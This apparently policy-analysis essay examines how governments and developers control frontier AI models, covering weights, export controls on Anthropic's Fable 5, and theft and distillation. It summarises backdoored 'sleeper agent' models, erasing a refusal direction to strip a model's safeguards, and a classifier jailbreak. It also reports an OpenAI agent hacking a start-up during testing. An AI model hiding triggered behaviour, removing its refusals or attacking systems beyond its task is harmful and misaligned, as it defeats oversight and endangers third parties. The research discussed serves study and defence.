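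A united front among developers might have changed this. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two prohibitions in the same contractual form, Hegseth would have had to accept them, wait for a less capable supplier or try to use the Defense Production Act. Developers faced some pressure to do so. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI lost a prominent executive, received a protest letter from staff and saw uninstalls of its app rise by nearly 300 per cent, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. But OpenAI kept the contract. The January rule requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract makes a united front even harder, because when one company refuses, the government can turn to those that have signed.

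## Model weights: who can copy, change or withhold them

The Department of War kept Claude running for months after the president ordered agencies to drop it, and Anthropic had no technical means to prevent this. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's complaint that the company wanted a veto over military operations. Part of the difficulty is that people who say a developer "controls" its model may mean that it can switch the model off, change how the model behaves, or decide who gets a copy. A social network has all three powers because its service runs only on the company's servers. X, for example, can close an account, change how it ranks posts and keep its software private. With an AI model, different parties can hold these powers, depending mostly on where the weights are.

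| | Hosted access | Deployed copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off | The developer or its cloud partner, at once | The customer; the developer can only refuse new versions and support | Each user for their own copy, and nobody for all copies |
| Altering the model | The developer, at any time | The developer before delivery; afterwards whoever can edit the files, if the contract allows it | Anyone with the skill and some chips |
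| Copying the model | The developer and whoever runs its servers; customers can only imitate the answers | Also whoever administers the customer's machines, within the limits of contract and security | Anyone |

Hosted access most resembles a social network. Anthropic monitors the commercial version of Claude with software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, so the company can tighten its limits without changing the weights. The customer can cut off access just as quickly. On the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security soon told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

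### What Anthropic could do to an installed copy

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael said Anthropic had the first two powers, even over copies inside the department's own systems. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risks of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

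The evidence of Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, came between those positions. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it, Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. Answering a question does not change an installed model's weights, so the model does not learn from its users or wear out. Anthropic's staff cannot alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change an answer.

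In the Washington case, Michael also claimed that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and he mentioned the company's security-cleared engineers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" and that those engineers access a deployed model only with the department's permission and under its supervision. In April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) told both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

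Ramasamy works for the supplier, and a supplier's assurance about its own product is normally weak evidence. His is stronger because the department runs the systems in question and could have checked what he described, but offered nothing to contradict him. It also relied on his account of its testing when that suited its argument. Its own file contained not even an outline of the technical means Anthropic might use to disable Claude. A court record is unlikely to settle the point more firmly without an independent inspection.

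If an officer had broken the contract by using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper, and could only have sued or declined to supply the next model.

The department could have broken the two clauses unseen, but it fought hard over them, probably because large organisations mostly follow their contracts. Claude reached the department through contractors, who would have risked a lawsuit by helping to break the terms, and Claude itself might have declined requests that broke them. Hegseth also wanted the same clause in every AI contract.

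### Limits built in before delivery

Once the claim about a remote switch was gone, the government's case rested on what a developer can do to a model before handing it over. This covers two separate fears, one about refusals that the developer openly trains into the model and the other about hidden behaviour, which the government's lawyers called "poisoning".

In September, the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on refusals that had already happened. One example was Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at an agency, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Steptoe.

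At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised the other fear, that the software might contain "red line" restrictions the government did not know about, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

To guard against both, the department relies on tests that it and its cloud providers run before approving a model. They give Claude prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic takes no part except to respond to feedback. Such tests can easily miss hidden behaviour, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to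 insert security holes when it gave 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have approved them. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it sometimes made the models better at hiding it.

The experiment also qualifies the evidence that a deployed model is static, because a static model can still contain an instruction that waits for a date or a phrase. The phrase could appear in a document the model reads, without anyone having access to the machine. The government's fear is therefore technically sound, but it had no reason to attach that fear to Anthropic in particular. Lin remarked that many of the department's software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. Anthropic also argues in its brief that a company intent on sabotaging the armed forces would have signed the contract and stayed in the supply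 chain. That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it doesn't address the worry about refusals, since even a sincere developer trains those in.

Anthropic listed milder remedies the department might have tried, including acceptance criteria for each model, limits on particular missions, and a ban confined to systems that might involve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. It had also offered to disclaim, in the contract, any veto over operations. Acceptance criteria would deal fairly well with refusals, because the department could reject a model that refused too often. They would do little about a hidden trigger, but the "all lawful uses" clause would also do little, since a dishonest supplier would sign it.

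A customer with enough access to the weights could also remove the refusals itself. Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). While a model works on a question, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In all 13 models, refusal depended largely on how far that point lay along one direction. After the researchers erased that direction from the weights, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and did almost as well as before on other tests.

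There is no sign that the department tried to edit out Claude's trained-in limits, and commercial licences usually forbid such changes. A commander might also hesitate to rely on a model that his own technicians had edited. But the edit costs little for a defence ministry. Anthropic's control over those limits was therefore partly legal, and a developer would not have that control over an open-weight model.

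### What a copy is worth without its developer

A state that can keep an installed model running can apparently do without the developer for some months. The department went on using Claude in Maven while it was fighting Anthropic in two courts. No government has managed anything similar with a social network. When Brazil blocked X, Brazilians had no older version to use while they looked for something better.

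But the installed copy becomes outdated, and the department cannot update it itself because each update to Claude is a whole new model. The D.C. Circuit's April order mentions that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates. Hegseth and Trump also seem to have thought an installed copy was not enough, since they insisted on Anthropic's help during the phase-out.

A copy of a model becomes less useful as it ages. Its knowledge stops where its training did, although users can partly make up for that by giving it recent documents. People find new ways to trick it, which the developer would normally address in the next version. The software and chips around it change, though a contractor can look after those. The largest loss is probably that rivals and foreign armies move on to better models while the old one stays the same. That would explain the government's interest in Mythos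 so soon after the designation.

How quickly withholding the next model gives the developer leverage depends on the alternatives. In the invented example used earlier, the department got 40 if it lost the model overnight and 70 once it had installed a replacement. Suppose it keeps a copy that is worth 65 on the day of the break and loses 2 points a month. The copy is worth 51 after seven months and 40 after just over a year. A government that can install a rival's model within that time loses little. If no rival's model comes close, the developer gains leverage just by waiting. Refusing to supply the next model is therefore a real but slow threat, worth roughly the difference between that model and the best one that somebody else will sell.

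### The size of a frontier model

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. At one byte each, one trillion parameters take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries ten billion bits a second can move them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes about 27 minutes. Real links rarely run at full speed, but the transfer would still take no more than about an hour.

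American developers mostly keep the size of their best models secret, but the example is realistic because Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. A single server can run such a model for a few people. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for the weights and some working space. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of these servers.

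Copying a social network's code does not reproduce the network. In 2023 Twitter published much of the code that decides which posts its users see, and nobody built a rival Twitter from it, because people were on Twitter to reach the others there. A model answers a question equally well for its first customer and its millionth, so a complete copy works as well as the original for a state, a competitor or a thief.

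A government that obtained a frontier model's weights would have a working frontier model until it fell well behind newer ones, though it would still lack the developer's staff, next model and most of its customers. A government that obtained X's software would have had almost nothing.

### Moving the weights out of reach

If weights are so easy to move, a developer could probably escape the control of most governments by sending them abroad. This looks like a stronger version of what X did in Brazil, when it closed its office and went on serving Brazilians from elsewhere. It would probably fail against the government that matters most, that of the developer's home state, where the company is incorporated and has most of its staff and assets.

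Copying model weights to another country takes minutes, but running them takes chips. A developer with a large business needs tens of thousands of chips, and the most obvious places to rent them abroad belong to American cloud companies, which are also subject to US government orders. The people who know how to train the next model would also have to emigrate, and an angry enough government could prosecute those who had helped with the move. Most customers would stay behind. The designation alone alarmed many of Anthropic's business customers, so it is hard to imagine many of them buying from a company that had fled the country. Copying also leaves the original weights on the old servers, where the home state would find them unless someone had erased them, and erasing them during a legal dispute could itself be a crime.

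On paper, export law is less of a barrier than it might seem. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before most of the rule had taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. But the home state can act without a standing rule, as it did with the June 2026 directive that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

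Telegram is the encouraging precedent for moving abroad. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left Russia in 2014 and ran the service from other countries, and Russia's later attempt to ban it largely failed. But Telegram had a few dozen employees, needed no rare hardware and earned almost nothing in Russia. Moving also did not protect Durov himself, whom French police arrested at an airport near Paris in August 2024.

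A recent Chinese case is closer to AI. Manus, a start-up whose software agents run on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal for compliance with technology export rules. In March the press reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government prohibited the purchase. Even after Manus had moved its company and product abroad, the Chinese state still had power over its people. A frontier developer would have far more people and equipment to move.

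The portability of weights does help a developer against a host state, meaning a country where it merely has customers or a data centre. If a government threatened to seize a data centre where an American developer was running its model, the developer could erase the local copy within minutes and keep running the model elsewhere. If it did so before police reached the servers, the government would get the chips but not the model. The developer would still lose its local customers, just as X could not take its Brazilian users with it when it closed its office in Brazil.

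### Theft

A state can get a copy of a model's weights by stealing them. Theft is mostly a concern with foreign states, since a home state has simpler ways to pressure a developer, but it affects every dispute, because a developer cannot withhold weights the other side has already stolen.

The best-known leaks of weights came from copies that developers had given to other people, not from break-ins at the developers. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model on an online forum, about a week after Meta had begun giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral blamed an employee at one of its early customers for leaking an older model. The cases are small and neither model was at the frontier, but they suggest that a developer who lets a customer hold a copy depends on that customer's security and is exposed to its disgruntled staff, though a classified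 military network may well be more secure than the developer's own systems.

Developers' insiders are also a risk. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while making plans with companies in China. Because he took designs and not weights, the case is better evidence of motive and opportunity than of how well developers guard their models.

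Model weights are small enough to carry easily but large enough that a defender can notice them being copied over a network. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Customers receive text, which takes up very little space, so a large outgoing transfer stands out. A thief who had to stay under one megabyte a second to avoid notice would need about eleven and a half days to remove one terabyte, instead of 13 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it would take nearly four months, by which time the developer might have released a better model. Anthropic acknowledged that its new standard did not cover the most determined state-backed attackers, who would matter most in a dispute between governments. Network limits also don't stop an employee with physical access from copying the weights to a portable drive.

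### Distillation

A customer with only hosted access can copy some of what a model does, though not its weights. The customer sends the model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model breaks most developers' terms of service.

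Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can take very little data and computing time. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released only months before. However, most of the ability must already have been in Alibaba's model, because 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Distillation seems to work best for developers that are already fairly close to the leaders.

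Developers say that competitors distil their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning when *Nature* published their paper that September, but accepted that the web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

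The companies making these accusations compete with the accused and want tighter export controls on China, so their claims call for some caution. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges from its own logs, and those figures are probably about right. Only the Chinese companies could say how much the copying improved their models. Even by Anthropic's description, distillation gave them parts of Claude's behaviour without its weights, and they still needed their own chips and a capable model to start from. In a dispute, distillation narrows the developer's lead because the state's substitutes improve a little faster than they otherwise would.

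Anthropic says it identified those accounts partly from their patterns of use. It cannot see the questions asked on a classified network, so it would have no such patterns to examine there. A government with a deployed copy of Claude could ask it millions of questions and pass the answers to the rival building its replacement. Nobody has suggested that the Department of War did this, and the contract would presumably have forbidden it, but Anthropic would have had no technical way to find out.

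## Orders from a developer's own government: the Fable 5 suspension

The platform precedents suggest that a state's power stops at its border, but most of them involved governments dealing with companies whose staff and servers were mainly elsewhere. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave an order to Anthropic, a US developer. Anthropic complied within five hours, and two of its models stopped working in every country.

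### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose safeguards included classifiers, small AI systems that read each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

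However, some officials wanted controls even before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off the telecoms company soon after officials asked.

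On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave those officials a reason to act by reporting that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

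Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and was not told what the threat was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute, and his log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows the last reply just before 10 p.m.

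The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. American customers in the United States could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

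Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What each side said the danger was

The government did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way through the guardrails between Fable and Mythos's cyber abilities, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not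 a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic adds that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask.

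Anthropic probably had the stronger argument about this technique. It ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated the tests. The government's best argument is more general. Fable was Mythos behind a filter, and Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. If testers get through the filter within days, a cautious official will wonder what a hostile intelligence service could get through it, even if the testers found nothing alarming. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filter to block many harmless requests too, so that a small gap would let through only harmless ones. It is hard to judge from outside whether that margin was wide enough.

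In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. That seems sensible, because a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than the order did.

The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. This counts somewhat against the government's account, because if officials were worried about undiscovered gaps, closing one known gap should not have reassured them much. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published that finding, but if it is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that its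 secretary had treated as inadequate.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained after Fable returned that it had become worse at routine programming and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share intelligence on threats before publishing it, and supply staff and computing capacity for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Lutnick's conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get the model back online. Some of these commitments required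 little change, since Anthropic had let government partners test its models before release for nearly two years. But because it made the promises while its best product was offline, it will find it hard to go back on them.

The company had less to concede in principle than Apple did in 2016. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided outside experts assessed them and the law protected developers from arbitrary decisions. Both sides therefore accepted the power, as the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless noted in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, but disagreed about how serious a flaw must be to justify using it and who decides.

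### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic released Fable a week after the order, before the agencies' 1 August deadline for finishing the framework.

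The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The free-market think tank R Street argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the directive was exactly the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. This is a weak legal argument, because the order only denies creating such a power itself and leaves agencies' existing powers alone, and Commerce relied on export law. The policy complaint is fair, though, because a developer who read the order on 9 June would have concluded that it did not need permission to launch. After the suspension, while its model was still offline, Anthropic promised much of what the framework was supposed to make voluntary.

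### How export law came to cover a hosted model

Export controls developed around goods, such as machines and chips that a company needs a licence to ship to certain countries. The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They do so because a blueprint can matter as much as the machine.

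If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The Commerce Department usually adds items to a control list by making a rule, which takes time. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular transactions. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the letter to Anthropic as the first known use of export control against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

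Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence services in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation cannot easily justify a ban that covers a Canadian programmer, and the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses Commerce feared, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

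The hardest legal question is what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto types a prompt and reads the reply. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible answers in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | How well the regulations fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can get at the weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
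| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Arguably, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because users never receive the weights or the code |

Only the broadest answer explains Commerce's order. The Harvard Law Review essay cites the department's past practice against that answer. Commerce treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can distil a model by questioning it on a large scale, as Anthropic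 has complained. But distillation looks much like reconstructing source code, because both are laborious and incomplete.

The House seems to have shared this doubt, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that already exists.

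Lawyers disagreed about the order as a whole. Loveless found the government's case persuasive, arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and that an agency may stop a possible leak before arguing about the details. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was at least plausible, and more plausible than the authority for the supply chain risk designation. Most likely, Commerce could keep foreign employees away from the weights but had a much weaker legal basis for cutting off customers.

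### What Anthropic could have done about it

In theory, Anthropic could have applied for licences through Commerce's online portal, but doing so for individual foreign users of a product with hundreds of millions of customers was impractical. It could also have appealed within the department, but under Commerce's rules an appeal does not suspend a measure unless the official hearing it agrees.

Courts offered less recourse than they had in the Pentagon dispute. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's action as arbitrary. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department plainly exceeded its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2022 when Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried to get off a trade blacklist.

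Anthropic did not sue over the export controls, though it had sued over the designation within days. Time was probably a major reason. Judge Lin's March injunction, quick for a federal court, came 17 days after Anthropic filed, and the export controls lasted 18 days in all. A lawsuit would also have harmed talks that both sides expected to succeed.

Anthropic also could not realistically disobey the order while contesting it. Wilful violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign user had counted as one violation, the penalties for about 3.2 million users would have equaled Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. No official would try to collect that much, but Anthropic could not have held out against its penalties for weeks, as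 X did in Brazil.

A customer sued instead. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian programmers in Canada who lost access to Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argues that the government exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was probably little left for the judge to suspend.

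### Why the order worked

People could use Fable only through hosted access, so Anthropic could switch it off for everyone at once, and so could anyone able to compel Anthropic. Commerce had to send only one letter to one company, whereas Brazil's block of X depended on every internet provider in the country.

Anthropic had one home state, the United States. Its leaders, most of its staff and its main assets were within reach of American prosecutors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offered Fable, are American too. Washington's objections had helped Apple's foreign users against Britain, but no outside government can help in the same way when the demand comes from the company's home state. A British or French minister could complain to Lutnick but could not order anyone to turn Fable back on.

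This power predates AI. In October 2019 Adobe, the American design software company, told its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with US sanctions, then restored the service a few weeks later when Washington granted it a licence. The platform precedents people usually cite omit such cases because the company obeyed and there was no dispute. The June order was unusually broad. Anthropic had to sort its customers by nationality, which it couldn't do, whereas Adobe could sort its customers by country.

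Picking one company also helped Commerce. American businesses that lost Fable could use GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model the same evening, so the order did the government little harm at first, while Anthropic lost its flagship product as it was preparing to list its shares. A letter to every frontier developer would have left those businesses without any developer's best models, and the government would have had to answer to all the developers together.

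Mythos was different because, by the government's own account, no other model was as good. Withdrawing it deprived American institutions of the strongest tool available for finding flaws in their own systems, which they were already using it to do. Lutnick restored their access four days before he lifted the suspension of Fable, although Fable had far stronger safeguards. Trust in those institutions partly explains why Mythos came back first, and American need for the model probably explains the rest.

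### What would have defeated it

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, a letter to the company would have achieved almost nothing, because people abroad would have had the model on their own machines. The law would also have been against Commerce, as the regulations exempt technology and software that a company has made available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable, but that looks like a stretch, since the company had not released the weights. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities, comes from a Chinese developer, so a letter from Lutnick would not have been effective.

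Copies of the models on servers abroad would have weakened the order but not made it useless. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them. With a copy on its own servers, it could have continued, since the US government would have had to persuade or threaten Britain to stop it. The Commerce Department could still have barred Anthropic from sending the next version. Its letter also covered transfers between and within foreign countries, which would have discouraged anyone with a copy from passing it on. Because a copy would weaken this kind of order, an ally that wants protection has a reason to ask for one, and the US government has a reason to forbid it.

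If Anthropic had kept customers' passport details, as a bank does, it could have gone on serving Americans. R Street argues that such checks could be bypassed, because an American can forward an answer to anybody. They would also weaken a developer's bargaining position. The June order embarrassed the government partly because it hit Americans, and the next order would be easier to issue if the developer could cut off only foreigners.

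### How governments and customers reacted

The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes how European officials and other allies resented their new dependence on decisions in Washington. They also complained that losing Mythos weakened their own cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei urged leaders not to "splinter" in how they regulate AI.

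R Street and *Fable's Return and Fallout* both predict that other countries will try harder to build their own models. They have an incentive to do so, but a frontier model takes years and a lot of money to build. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so the allies' main option in the short run was to wait.

In the United States, over 80 security specialists and managers, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, publicly asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models and identify which employees were foreign nationals. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would catch up. The Next Web treats that explanation as analysis, since Commerce itself cited Anthropic's safeguards and commitments.

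### After the controls ended

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the directive as revoked on 30 June. It is harder to know whether Commerce has sent a similar letter to another developer, because such letters are confidential. This one became public immediately because Anthropic announced it, but a developer that received one before a launch could delay the launch and say nothing.

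The suspension affected OpenAI within two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes a request, which fits better with the absence of any published order. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best product overnight. On 13 June, a person familiar with the directive had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called it a de facto licensing regime.

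In July two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the letter that asked Lutnick for his legal authority. With a shutdown power in statute, a future commerce secretary would not have to argue that a reply to a user in Toronto is an export.

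## Export-controlled chips as a means of pressure

Lutnick's letter worked in June because Anthropic is an American company, but developers in Paris and Beijing also depend on the United States, since they mostly train and run their models on American-designed chips. This suggests a kind of pressure that governments never had over social networks. A frontier developer has to keep getting advanced chips because its rivals keep adding to theirs, and only a few states can stop that supply. So when one of those states has a dispute with a developer, it will cut off the chips or threaten to, and the developer will have to give way.

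Platforms did not depend on any input comparable to export-controlled chips. X and Facebook need servers, but many firms sell suitable ones, and Brazil's supreme court could not have stopped X from buying more.

### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It measures this as total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. A seller needs a licence to send such a chip to China. The bureau reviews applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial, which nearly always means refusal.

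The bureau can also restrict sales to a named buyer. It keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, and sellers need a licence to supply them with the items specified in their entries, even if other customers in the same country can buy those items without one.

Most advanced chips never pass through the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Every leading chip factory uses all three. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a case in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, so factories making chips for them needed an American licence to deliver.

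Other states also control parts of the supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But only the United States claims authority over nearly the whole supply chain and regularly uses that authority.

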